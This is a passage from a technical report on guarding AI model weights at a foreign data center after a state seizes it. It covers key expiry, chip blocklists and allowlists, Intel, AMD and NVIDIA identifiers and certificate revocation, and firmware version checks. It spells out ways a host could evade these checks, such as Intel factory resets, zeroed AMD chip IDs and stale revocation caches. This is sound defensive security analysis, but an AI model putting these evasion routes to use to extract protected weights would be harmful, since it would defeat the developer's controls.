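The rate for 32,000 GPUs is probably the best single replacement for the Llama 3 figure because it is recent and based on 678 classified interruptions. Lablup's cluster uses the same GPU as the example, but it had only 17 failures, so its true *M* could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 2,800.

Training faults are an imperfect guide to how long a model server will run, because a large training job usually stops when any part of it fails, even if the same failure would not stop a model server. About a third of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs came from software bugs, network faults, communication timeouts, numerical errors and host maintenance. Excluding these raises the estimated number of servers that last 90 days from 325 to about 348 of the 400. A training operator also removes servers that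 become slow, which a host could keep using.

Faults also cluster on bad machines. In Lablup's study, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a training job. If the example's servers differ as much, the weak ones will fail early and the others will outlast the estimate. A seized site might also lose servers faster than the formula predicts, for example because of poor cooling or a lack of spare parts, and one power failure could stop all 400 at once.

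The data from model serving matter more because they show how much depends on the developer's software. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues followed 918 GPUs, most of them B200s, for 18 weeks and counted 5,762 restarts of the serving program. They confirmed only three episodes that required a GPU reset, but there may have been more. Another 810 restarts happened on machines that had reported a serious GPU error in the same week, and the records don't establish whether the errors caused them.

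The cluster ran about 150 copies of its serving programs at a time, so each restarted about every three days. If the example's 400 servers crashed as often and every crash forced a new key request, about 47 would be left after a week and about six after two weeks. If the software kept the key through crashes and only the confirmed GPU resets forced a new request, 393 would be left after three months. The cluster's crashed programs restarted inside the same pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a job. NVIDIA's confidential design gives each pod its own virtual machine, so a crash alone would not necessarily remove the key.

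A host that wants to extract the weights needs only one running copy. Under the formula's assumptions, the expected time until the last of 400 servers fails is

(*M*/*g*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/400) ≈ 6.6 × *M*/*g*

That is almost eight years at the rate for 32,000 GPUs and almost three at the rate for 100,000 GPUs. Fault rates won't stay constant for that long, but a developer can't count on hardware faults to remove every running copy while the model is still valuable.

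### Keys that expire

Time-limited keys, such as those under the Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule, shorten this window only if the protected software enforces the expiry with a clock the host can't set. The GPU's timing functions are a poor substitute because NVIDIA lists them as inaccurate in confidential mode. The software could instead limit the number of answers, which would need no clock because it could keep the count in protected memory.

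## Blocklisting individual chips

When the developer blocks the example site, the key broker refuses requests made under that site's account. But the host could move the 60 idle servers to a data center the developer still trusts and connect them there. Like any other customer's machines, they would send evidence that their chips are genuine and running approved software. To refuse them without cutting off everyone else at that data center, the developer has to recognize the individual chips.

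A developer can blocklist an individual chip because attestation evidence, or the certificate behind it, usually contains an identifier for the chip. Some identifiers last as long as the chip does, but a host can replace or hide others.

### Intel's platform identifiers

An Intel server backs its evidence with a provisioning certificate, which Intel designed for SGX, an older kind of TEE, and also uses for TDX. Intel (2020) defines three fields in it that look like identifiers:

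- The Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) is 16 bytes long and unique to a processor or to a "platform instance".
- The platform instance ID, also 16 bytes, appears only in certificates for servers with several processors.
- The FMSPC, six bytes long, describes the processor's family and model. Every server of the same type shares it, so a developer that listed it would block them all.

The PPID and the platform instance ID stay the same through firmware updates. However, a platform instance is a set of shared keys, which the owner can replace. In a server with several processors, the processors generate these keys at random when they first start together. Intel's factory reset option in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, deletes the keys. At the next boot, the processors generate new keys and form a new platform instance. The owner registers it with Intel, whose registration service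 returns the new instance's PPID.

A host can therefore give a blocklisted server a new identity from a BIOS menu, as long as it can reach Intel's service. Each processor also has a registration ID, but the certificate doesn't include it, so the developer never sees it. Only Intel could use that ID to revoke the processor.

The reset requires a reboot, which ends any running copy. SGX derives its sealing keys partly from the platform keys, so a reset would also make the data key unreadable if the developer had sealed it to the 40 servers with SGX. The host would probably reset only the other 60 servers, which have no running copy or sealed key.

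### AMD's chip ID and what a host can hide

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the report that an AMD processor produces for a protected virtual machine. The report's 64-byte CHIP_ID field holds an identifier unique to the processor. The processor normally signs the report with a key derived from its own secrets and its firmware version. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), that key's certificate repeats the identifier in its hwID field. The hwID field is 64 bytes long on the Milan and Genoa generations and 8 bytes on Turin, so a developer with a mixed fleet needs a blocklist that handles both lengths.

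The developer should list this identifier rather than the signing key, because the key changes with the firmware version and the host can choose to report an older version. Certificate serial numbers can't identify a chip either, because AMD generates these certificates on request and gives every one the serial number zero.

The host controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, and AMD gives the hypervisor two masking switches. One fills CHIP_ID with zeros in every report. A careful verifier can still identify the chip, because only that chip's certificate will verify the signature, and the certificate contains hwID. The other stops the processor from signing reports with any key, and a verifier should reject an unsigned report.

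Cloud companies can hide more by enrolling with AMD for their own signing key, which AMD derives from a secret it keeps for each provider. The host can also forbid virtual machines from using the chip's own key instead. Under AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the provider key's certificate names the provider and has no hwID. If the host also fills CHIP_ID with zeros, the verifier learns which company runs the machine but not which machine. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing this evidence, accordingly pairs the chip ID with the chip's key and the provider's ID with the provider's key.

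A developer could refuse the provider's ID, but that would cut off all of the provider's sites. To refuse individual AMD chips, it has to require the chip's own key from the start. This is easy to enforce because each attestation report has a field that records which kind of key signed it.

### NVIDIA's GPU identifier

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the facts that NVIDIA's verification software reports about each GPU. The useful claim for blocklisting individual chips is `ueid`, the universal entity ID. Two other claims, `hwmodel` and `oemid`, give the GPU's model and the maker of its firmware, so many GPUs share the same values. Version 1.0 of the claims also included a GPU UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 do not, so a developer whose inventory records only UUIDs could not match them to current claims.

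A GPU's `ueid` is probably permanent, because the name comes from the Entity Attestation Token standard, which requires the identifier never to change. NVIDIA does not guarantee this in its list, so a developer that depends on the `ueid` should get NVIDIA's confirmation and compare a GPU's value before and after a firmware update.

| Identifier | Permanent? | How a host could get past a blocklist entry |
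|---|---|---|
| Intel PPID, server with one processor | Probably | Replace the processor |
| Intel PPID and platform instance ID, server with several processors | No | Reset the server and register it again |
| AMD chip ID, report signed with the chip's key | Yes | Replace the processor |
| AMD chip ID, report signed with a provider's key | Yes | Fill the field with zeros |
| NVIDIA `ueid` | Probably | Replace the GPU |

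### A deny rule and one request

Intel runs a verification service, Intel Trust Authority, that checks a processor and up to eight GPUs together and returns one signed token. Intel (2026) publishes sample policies for it, written in Rego, a language for access rules, that check test results, GPU models and driver versions. The rule below follows the same pattern but refuses one server and one GPU. PLATFORM-17 and UEID-131 are placeholders for the real identifiers.

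```rego
import rego.v1

blocked_platforms := {"PLATFORM-17"}
blocked_gpus := {"UEID-131"}

default match := false

match if {
    count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 8
    platform := input.tdx.platform_instance_id
    not platform in blocked_platforms
    every key in object.keys(input.nvgpu.claim_details) {
        id := input.nvgpu.claim_details[key].ueid
        not id in blocked_gpus
    }
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
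}
```

Suppose the developer's broker applies this rule to each token before releasing a key, and the host moves the listed GPU from server 17 to a new server that isn't on any list.

1. The new server starts the approved software, which collects evidence from the processor and all eight GPUs.
2. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. All the chips are genuine and their measurements match, so the overall result is true.
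3. The broker receives the token and runs the rule. There are eight GPUs, and the platform instance ID is not PLATFORM-17, so the request passes the first checks.
4. One of the eight GPUs has the identifier UEID-131. The rule requires every GPU to pass, so `match` keeps its default value, false, and the broker withholds the data key.

The rule copies each identifier into a variable before comparing it. If the identifier is missing, that step fails and the broker refuses the request. A shorter rule that compared the field directly would let the request through, because looking up a missing value fails in Rego and `not` turns that failure into a pass. An equivalent rule for AMD would also have to reject an all-zero chip ID. The Intel rule above refuses every single-processor server, because those servers have no platform instance ID. A developer that uses them would need to check the PPID instead.

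The token in Intel's example is valid for five minutes, so if the developer put the rule in Intel's service, a new blocklist entry could take that long to take effect. A broker that runs the rule itself can refuse the server immediately, because the old token contains the same identifiers.

### Blocklist or allowlist

A blocklist admits every genuine chip that isn't on it, whereas an allowlist admits only chips the developer has enrolled. With an allowlist, the developer revokes access by deleting entries. For the example site, either list would have 4,000 GPU identifiers and at least 500 processor identifiers.

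Suppose that after the seizure the developer relies only on a complete blocklist and leaves the site's account open. The 60 idle servers get no key, so the host has 440 working servers. The host then brings in 50 new servers of the same type. They have genuine chips, can run the approved software, and can read the encrypted file from the site's storage. The blocklist has no entry for them, so the broker sends them the key and the host has 490 working servers. With an allowlist, the broker would refuse all 50.

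An incomplete inventory causes a similar failure. Suppose the developer's records missed 25 of the site's 500 servers. Of those 25, 20 are running, 3 are off and 2 have sealed keys. The host can now start the 3 that are off, which gives it 443 servers. It can also restart the 20 running servers any number of times, so faults no longer reduce their number.

A gap in a blocklist goes unnoticed until the host uses it, whereas a server missing from an allowlist can't start the model. With an allowlist, the operator would have complained on the first day, and the developer would have discovered the mistake long before the seizure.

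| What happens after the seizure | Working servers with a blocklist | Working servers with an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory, no new servers | 440 | 440 |
| Host adds 50 unlisted servers | 490 | 440 |
| Inventory had missed 25 servers | 443 | 440 |
| Host resets the 60 idle servers (Intel, several processors); list covers processors only | 500 | 440 |

The last row assumes that the host can register the servers with Intel again. If the blocklist also included the servers' GPUs, the broker would still refuse the servers, because resetting Intel's platform keys doesn't change NVIDIA's identifiers. The host would have to find 480 replacement GPUs for the 60 servers. Blocklisting the GPUs in such machines is therefore more useful than blocklisting the processors, provided that `ueid` is permanent.

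An allowlist also limits what an attacker could do with a signing key stolen from a chip, because the key must come from a chip that is still enrolled. With only a blocklist in place, the attacker could buy any genuine chip, extract its key in a laboratory and sign false evidence under an identity the developer has never seen. AMD's provider-level keys would undermine the allowlist's protection because they are unique to a provider and firmware version rather than to a chip. An attacker who extracted a key from one of the provider's machines could sign a report with another machine's chip ID.

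An allowlist causes delays for honest sites. When an operator replaces a failed GPU, the server can't start the model until the developer enrolls the new part. The same problem follows Intel's factory reset, which Intel suggests as an alternative to the normal procedure for adding a replacement processor. The developer can reduce the delays by enrolling spare parts in advance. It should take the identifiers from signed evidence collected before deployment, since an operator's spreadsheet could be wrong or deliberately incomplete.

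An allowlist seems clearly better for a few hundred known servers in a country where seizure is a real possibility. A blocklist makes more sense when the developer can't know the hardware in advance, such as when customers rent servers from a large cloud provider, or as an emergency measure for chips reported stolen.

### Seized chips at another site

A blocklist is useful when the developer wants to block certain chips but keep other sites running. If the developer has disabled the wrapping key everywhere, the blocklist adds nothing, because no server can get the data key.

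Suppose the developer also serves an honest site in a neighboring country with the same software. Removing the software's measurement from the key-release policy would stop restarts at both sites. Closing only the seized site's account would keep the honest one running, but the host could then ship its 60 idle servers across the border, or leave them in place and have a company it controls request keys through its own account. In either case, the requests to the developer's broker would come from a valid account and approved software, and only the chip identifiers would link the servers to the seized site. If the developer adds those chips to a blocklist, or deletes them from an allowlist, the broker refuses them and the honest site keeps working.

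Every broker that can release the data key needs the same blocklist. If another customer runs a broker on its own premises, the developer has to update that broker's list before the seized chips arrive there.

The list is also ineffective if the other customer cooperates with the host. That customer can obtain the key on its own enrolled servers and let the host use the model there, or try to extract the weights. The developer would then have to close the whole account.

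### Refusing a chip does not switch it off

A blocklist changes only the verifier's or broker's response, not the chip. The 400 running servers continue operating, and the 60 idle ones can run any other model whose weights the host has, including the many that anyone can download. Disabling the hardware would require a shutdown mechanism built into the chip or its firmware.

NVIDIA opposes such a mechanism. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would allow advanced chips to be exported only if they have a way to verify their location, which is different from a remote off switch.

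## Certificate revocation by the chip vendor

A blocklist works only at the brokers that use it. A chip vendor can have a chip refused much more widely by revoking its certificate, which verifiers rely on to tell genuine chips from fake ones. Every verifier that checks the vendor's revocation data will then reject evidence from that chip, including verifiers at companies the developer has never dealt with. The developer can request a revocation, but the vendor decides whether to grant it.

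### The chain from the vendor's root key to one chip

A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a key. Chip vendors arrange certificates in a chain. The root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for a key in the chip. A verifier starts from the root certificate, which it already trusts, and checks each signature down to the one on the evidence. Revoking any certificate in the chain also invalidates everything below it.

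Intel has one intermediate key for single-processor servers and another for multi-processor servers. These keys sign the chip-level certificates, which last about seven years. The chip-level key certifies an attestation key inside the processor, and that key signs the evidence for both SGX and TDX. Intel can therefore disable an attestation key by revoking the chip-level certificate above it.

AMD has a separate root key for nearly every product, and IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes one intermediate certificate that covers a whole product family. NVIDIA's chain for a GPU has five certificates. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, attestation fails if NVIDIA has revoked any of them.

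### Signed lists and live queries

Intel and AMD publish certificate revocation lists, which are signed files containing the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Each list normally gives the date of the next update, and a verifier that has downloaded the list can use it offline until then. The host can't remove an entry without invalidating the vendor's signature, but it may be able to withhold the list or supply an older one.

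NVIDIA answers live queries about a certificate's status through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In a sample exchange from NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the answer is valid for 24 hours. The issuer's name suggests that the sample concerns a certificate for firmware reference values, so answers about GPU certificates may be valid for a different period.

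### The smallest unit each vendor can revoke

An Intel chip-level certificate belongs to one server at one firmware level. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that the owner can boot the server with older processor firmware and use the older keys. To shut out a server, Intel would therefore have to revoke its certificate for every firmware level that verifiers still accept. If each of the example site's 500 servers had four such certificates, Intel would have to add 2,000 entries to its revocation list.

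A host could still escape those entries by resetting a server with several processors and registering it again. Intel can prevent this by revoking the processors themselves. Its registration service keeps a database of certificates for individual processors and rejects a server if Intel has revoked any of its processors. Intel lists the error, `InvalidOrRevokedPackage`, for both registrations and requests for new chip-level certificates. Intel would still need the entries as well, because revoking only the processors would leave the host free to use certificates it had already downloaded.

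The developer would also have to tell Intel which machines to revoke. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announces an Intel tool that extracts platform instance IDs from certificates and attestation evidence. The tool gets the processors' registration IDs from the platform manifest, a file the server produces for registration. Intel may be able to match the two kinds of ID from its own records, but a developer would be safer collecting the manifests before deployment.

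AMD's revocation list almost certainly can't cover an individual chip's certificate, because all AMD chip certificates share the serial number zero. AMD doesn't state this limit outright, but its key-service specification supports it. The specification puts the list's address in the root and intermediate certificates but shows no such field for chip certificates. It also doesn't authorize the intermediate key, which signs the chip certificates, to sign revocation lists.

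The smallest unit AMD can revoke is therefore a product line, such as all Milan processors worldwide. Revoking Genoa's intermediate certificate would also disable the Siena line, which shares it. It would not disable the provider-level keys that AMD issues to cloud companies, because AMD signs those with a different intermediate key for each product. The pkg.go.dev documentation for a library that checks AMD evidence also gives a separate revocation list address for the provider-level keys.

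AMD could perhaps stop issuing certificates for one processor. But a host that had already saved a certificate could keep using it until its seven-year validity ended. AMD even invites customers to fetch certificates in advance for firmware it hasn't yet released.

NVIDIA can revoke GPUs individually because its status service checks each device's certificate. In its troubleshooting guide, NVIDIA advises anyone whose GPU fails this check to stop using it and get a replacement. Covering the example site this way would take 4,000 revocations. NVIDIA could instead revoke a certificate higher in the chain, but that would also disable other customers' GPUs, and the guide doesn't list how many GPUs share each certificate.

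| Vendor | How it publishes revocations | Smallest unit | How long an old result stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Signed list for each intermediate key | One server at one firmware level; one processor at registration | 30 days |
| AMD | Signed list for each product | Product line | Not given in the key-service specification |
| NVIDIA | Live status query | One GPU | 24 hours in the sample answer |

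### The TEE.fail revocation of November 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that they had obtained a genuine Intel attestation key and built a bot that used it to issue false attestations. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (October 28, 2025) credits a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University and describes the work as extending earlier physical attacks to newer servers.

Ordinary checks couldn't catch the false evidence, because the signature came from a real key with a valid chain back to Intel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the team produced TDX evidence with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A key-release policy that required a particular measurement would have rejected that evidence, but not false evidence that contained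 the approved measurement.

Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. In a notice on its community forum, it asked everyone running an SGX or TDX verifier to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9. With the new list, the bot's evidence should fail verification. The notice gives addresses only for the list covering multi-processor servers, so refreshing the single-processor list would not have been enough.

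Intel also warned about a verification tool that came in a zip file with the bot. The file included an old copy of the revocation list, and the tool would keep accepting the bot's evidence as long as it used that copy. On November 10, an up-to-date verifier could have rejected this false evidence while the bundled tool accepted it.

The new list came 12 days after Intel's announcement, and Intel may have known about the key for longer. A verifier that had downloaded the old list just before the update could have kept using it for up to 30 more days, until December 9. For about six weeks, it would then have accepted evidence from a key publicly known to be bad.

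Intel could act because the bot made the misuse obvious. A state that extracted a key and used it for only a few discreet requests would leave much less evidence. In its notice, Intel invites anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine key to report it to its product security team, but doesn't state what proof it wants or how quickly it would respond. In the Intel forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take and when verifiers would start rejecting a leaked key. The thread shows no reply.

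An honest owner whose server key has leaked can probably recover with a factory reset, but a host could use the same reset to get around the revocation. Intel would have to decide whether the owner was honest before also revoking the processors.

### What the verifier has to do

A revocation has no effect at a verifier that never checks for it. For Intel's lists, a careful verifier does the following before it accepts a chip:

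1. It obtains the current list and refuses the chip if no list is available.
2. It checks Intel's signature on the list.
3. It checks that the date for the next update hasn't passed.
4. It compares the list's number with the last one it saw and rejects an older list.
5. It looks up the serial number of each certificate in the chain.

The first check is easy to get wrong, because an operator who wants a reliable service may prefer to continue when a download fails. A bug report on Immunefi, a platform for reporting software flaws, describes a program that makes this mistake. It checks Amazon's revocation lists for Nitro, the company's system for isolated computing, but continues if the check produces an error. An attacker with a revoked key could get past such a program by blocking the download.

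NVIDIA's remote attestation service handles failures more safely. It has separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown one and a failure to reach the status service, and it returns an empty claim with each. A broker that releases keys only on a positive result will withhold them in all three cases. A fault in NVIDIA's status service could therefore also stop honest sites from starting their servers.

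A verifier that queries the status service directly should include a nonce, which is optional in OCSP. NVIDIA's sample command leaves it out, so someone who controls the network could replay an old "good" answer for a revoked GPU until that answer expired.

### When the host runs the cache

Most Intel verifiers use a cached revocation list instead of requesting it from Intel for each verification. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* says that the terms of its certificate service require a cache and forbid such per-verification requests during production work. The cache can run on each server or centrally in the operator's infrastructure. Its revocation lists expire 30 days after download.

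Intel publishes a reference version of this caching service. According to its design guide (Intel, 2023), when a verifier requests the revocation list for chip-level certificates, the cache returns its stored list if it has one. The steps for this request include no check of the list's age. If the cache has no stored list, it either fetches one from Intel or returns an error, depending on its settings. The service can refresh its data on a schedule or on request, but the cache's operator controls both.

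In the example, the developer runs its verifier at home and can run the cache there too, so the host can't affect which list the verifier receives. A server at the site needs its own chip certificate to produce evidence, but not the revocation list. The developer can also refresh its cache as soon as Intel announces a revocation.

Suppose instead that the site has its own broker and verifier, and both read from a cache that the host controls. The cache last downloaded the revocation list two days before the seizure, and Intel revokes the site's certificates 12 days after the seizure. The table shows what each verifier would do if an idle server requested the data key.

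| Days after the seizure | Verifier at the developer's home site | Verifier at the seized site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Accepts the chip | Accepts the chip |
| 12 to 28 | Rejects it | Accepts it, using the old list |
| After 28 | Rejects it | Rejects it, because the old list has expired or the new one contains the chip |

The host can keep out a revocation by stopping the cache from downloading a new list, but only until the old list expires. After that, the on-site verifier stops accepting any server, even if Intel never revokes anything. The verifier must enforce the expiry date with a clock that the host can't set back. If the verifier runs as ordinary software on the host's machines, the host can change it to ignore the date.

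The date can also be much further off. Intel's setup guide gives 30 days for all the data that verifiers need, but the guide's sample root list runs from April 3, 2023 to April 2, 2024. The root list covers intermediate certificates, so a host with a list like that could hide the revocation of an intermediate certificate for up to a year.

NVIDIA sells access to an on-premises service called Trust Outpost, which customers can use only under an agreement with the company. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a cache for status answers and firmware reference values, suited to sites with strict data-sovereignty rules or no outside connection. If the status answers expire after a day, as in NVIDIA's sample, a disconnected site would need new ones daily. Trust Outpost might use longer-lasting answers or accept expired ones, and a developer should find out which before relying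 on it abroad. The agreement could let NVIDIA stop supplying new answers to a seized site, although the description doesn't mention such a right.

### Would a vendor revoke chips because a state seized them?

A seized chip is still genuine, so the vendor would be revoking an accurate certificate. In the TEE.fail case, by contrast, Intel had public proof that someone was using a genuine key to sign false evidence.

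The vendors' technical documents give little guidance on when a vendor would revoke a certificate. Intel's certificate specification and AMD's key-service specification define the revocation lists without giving grounds for adding an entry. Intel's registration service accepts only processors "in good standing", but its description doesn't explain how a processor loses that standing. NVIDIA's guide explains what users should do about a revoked GPU but not when NVIDIA would revoke one. None of these documents mentions seizure or a request from a software company.

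A developer could argue that seizure alone justifies revocation, because it gives the host unlimited physical access to the chips, and TEE.fail showed that a genuine key can leak under physical attack. By the time anyone can prove misuse, the host may already have the data key. A cautious vendor might therefore treat every chip in a seized building as compromised, as many companies would treat a stolen laptop.

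The vendors have so far left physical security to their customers. Intel repeats in its announcement that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD takes the same position, according to the Ritual employee's essay. They may well say that a change of custody is the customer's problem too.

The vendor also has commercial reasons not to revoke certificates. The chips may serve other customers who have nothing to do with the model, and foreign governments would be less willing to buy hardware whose certificates an American company might revoke in a dispute. NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches in its GPUs. Revoking a certificate doesn't turn a GPU off, but the effect might be similar for a buyer who depends on confidential computing.

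The vendor's home government could change this calculation by ordering a revocation. The Ritual employee argues in the essay that US authorities could secretly compel Intel or AMD to hand over individual chips' keys, but calls this speculative. A revocation order would be harder to keep secret, because anyone, including the host, can download Intel's revocation list. It would also need a different legal basis, because the national security letters discussed in the essay are demands for records.

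Without such an order or an agreement made in advance, Intel and NVIDIA would probably wait for evidence that someone had misused a key. AMD would be even less likely to help, since it would have to revoke a whole product line to cut off the chips in one building. A developer shouldn't make vendor revocation its main defense. Before deployment, it could try to get vendors to agree to terms such as treating a confirmed loss of physical control over the hardware as a key compromise.

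### Copies that vendor revocation can reach

Suppose the example's servers have Intel processors, and both Intel and NVIDIA agree to revoke every chip at the site. The 60 idle servers can then no longer get the data key from any broker whose verifier has current revocation data. If the developer has already closed its own broker to the site, the revocation changes nothing at that broker. The host still has up to 440 working servers.

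Vendor revocation also works at brokers that have never received the developer's blocklist. If the host ships the 60 servers abroad, they will fail attestation there too, and other AI companies' brokers would also refuse them. But if a customer's broker uses an outdated revocation list, the servers can still get the key from it. Like a blocklist, vendor revocation doesn't stop new servers that the host buys later.

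Vendor revocation doesn't affect the 400 running servers, and it can't recall a data key that a broker released on false evidence before the vendor acted.

Revocation also doesn't stop the 40 servers with sealed keys. Intel notes that a server missing from its registration service still has SGX enabled and loses only remote attestation. Revoking a certificate similarly leaves the chip's own secrets in place, so the processor can still unseal the data key. The protected software may also check the GPUs, but a server built to start during a network outage has to use saved status responses or do without them. The developer could require the software to get a fresh response from NVIDIA before it unseals the key, but then the server couldn't start during an outage, which is the reason for sealing the key.

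## Raising the minimum firmware version

Intel may never revoke the certificates of the chips in a seized building, but it publishes security fixes every few months, and firmware that lacks them becomes out of date. Attestation evidence shows which firmware a server runs, so a verifier can refuse a server that lacks a fix, even if its chips are genuine and not on a blocklist. The developer can raise the minimum version itself or wait for the vendor to raise it in its reference data.

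### Security version numbers

Vendors give each part of a chip's firmware a security version number (SVN), an integer that only goes up and is separate from the ordinary release number. AMD also calls this number a security patch level and uses it to prevent rollback, the installation of older firmware with known flaws.

For an Intel server running TDX, a verifier compares up to 33 of these numbers. Seventeen come from the server's chip-level certificate and cover parts such as the startup firmware and the microcode (the processor's own updatable code). The other 16 come from the attestation evidence and cover parts such as the TDX module (the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines).

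Intel publishes a signed reference file for each type of server, which lists firmware levels from newest to oldest. If *s*ᵢ is the server's number for part *i*, and *m*ⱼᵢ is the minimum that level *j* sets for that part, the verifier looks for the first level where

*s*ᵢ ≥ *m*ⱼᵢ for every *i*

and reads the status listed beside it. If no level fits, the firmware is unsupported. Here is an invented reference file with only three numbers per level:

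| Level | Microcode | Startup firmware | TDX module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | UpToDate |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | OutOfDate |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | OutOfDate |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Revoked |

A server with the numbers 9, 4 and 5 has unusually new microcode but still fails level 1 because its TDX module is too old. It meets level 2, so its status is OutOfDate. If the operator installs module 6, the server becomes UpToDate. A server with the numbers 5, 4 and 6 has a current module, but its microcode fails the first three levels, so its status is Revoked.

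Intel defines seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The firmware has every fix that the reference data enforces |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but the protected program may need defenses of its own |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but the server's settings may need changing |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but both of these may be necessary |
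| OutOfDate | The firmware lacks an enforced fix |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The firmware lacks a fix, and the settings may need changing |
| Revoked | The server is not trustworthy at this firmware level |

"Revoked" here applies to a firmware level, so an update can remove it. A revoked certificate stays revoked whatever the owner installs.

### Intel's early and default data

When a flaw requires new firmware, Intel releases the fixed component, then issues new certificates and reference data for it, in a process called TCB recovery. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, verifiers can request the new data starting on the day of public disclosure, but it becomes the default only 12 months later.

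| Recovery | Available on request | Default |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

TCB-R 21 fixes flaws in TDX that involve reading or writing outside the permitted memory. On this schedule, the default data in December 2026 will still be from TCB-R 20. A verifier using that data will report a server without the February fix as UpToDate if the server has the earlier fixes.

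To get the early data, the developer adds `update=early` to its verifier's requests for Intel's reference files. It can instead request a particular edition with `tcbEvaluationDataNumber=21`, but a request with both settings fails. With `update=early`, the verifier switches to each new recovery on the day of disclosure, possibly before honest operators can get the update. With a fixed number, the developer chooses when to switch. Intel stops serving an edition once the default edition is newer, so the developer has to raise the number from time to time. Requests for the reference files on Intel's own attestation programs need the same setting.

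A broker and verifier on the host's premises could keep accepting unpatched servers until February 10, 2027 without any tampering, because Intel would supply the default data. The developer can prevent this by writing the broker's protected software to reject reference files numbered below 21. Intel's signature covers the number in each file.

### How long vulnerable machines stayed trusted in 2022

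A long delay before enforcement has already exposed secrets. *SoK: SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) examined how quickly Intel's fixes reached machines that used SGX. Two months after Intel disclosed a group of flaws on August 9, 2022, affected machines still passed attestation with the status "trusted".

Intel had planned to complete the recovery by March 7, 2023, 210 days after disclosure. After the researchers reported their findings, Intel moved the date up to November 29, 2022, for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. The default delay is now 12 months, longer than the 210 days Intel first planned, although a verifier can now avoid it by requesting early data.

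The researchers used the gap to attack Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs inside SGX to keep their data private. They registered a vulnerable server as an ordinary member of the network and extracted a 32-byte secret shared by every member, which let them decrypt the internal state of every program on the network. The example site's shared data key creates the same weakness.

The researchers' other target was PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted Blu-ray discs on PCs. Its maker knowingly accepted machines with outdated firmware because refusing them would have meant losing customers, and the researchers extracted the disc keys. A key broker that accepts OutOfDate servers to keep its customers online exposes its keys to the same risk.

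Part of the delay came from computer makers, who had to put Intel's microcode into their own BIOS updates. The researchers collected updates from six makers and measured how long each took to patch half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125, and the median maker took 52. These figures count only the time until updates became available, so installation would have taken longer. The study looked at an older form of SGX attestation, and Intel has since added ways to install some fixes without a new BIOS.

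### AMD's version-bound keys

The IETF explains that an AMD processor's signing key depends on both the processor's own secret and its firmware version, so each certificate covers one processor with one set of firmware. Certificates for the Milan and Genoa generations list four patch levels, including those of the bootloader and the microcode, and certificates for Turin list five.

According to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, a processor can compute the keys for its current firmware and older versions, but not for newer ones. A host that keeps old firmware therefore can't produce a valid signature for the new version. If the host edits the version number in the evidence, the signature no longer verifies.

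AMD raises the minimum patch level after it fixes a flaw, but its key service has no equivalent of Intel's status list and still issues certificates for old versions without marking them as outdated. The developer therefore has to follow AMD's security notices, work out the lowest acceptable patch levels and put them in its own rule.

This protection depends on no one learning the processor's secret. Someone who physically extracted it could derive the keys for every firmware version, including ones the processor had never run, so raising the minimum version would not stop them.

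### NVIDIA's reference manifests

NVIDIA publishes reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that list the hashes a verifier should expect from a GPU. NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction* says the company generates them when it builds each driver and each version of the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The sample manifest in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* covers driver 590.16 on the GB100, a Blackwell chip.

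The verifier reads the driver version from the GPU, fetches the manifest for that version and compares the hashes. A match shows that the driver is a genuine copy of its version, but an old driver with known flaws still passes because it matches its own manifest.

NVIDIA retires a driver or VBIOS version by revoking the certificate behind that version's manifest. Its status service has covered manifests for the H100's driver and VBIOS since July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Releases*. If the service returns "revoked", the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and the user must switch to a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked, according to NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's own certificate, however, the owner needs another GPU.

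NVIDIA can also put a manifest's certificate on hold, which sets a warning in the verifier's output. A strict key-release rule should check for the warning as well as the overall result. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the manifest's status for each supported combination of GPU, VBIOS and driver, so a developer can check a version before requiring it.

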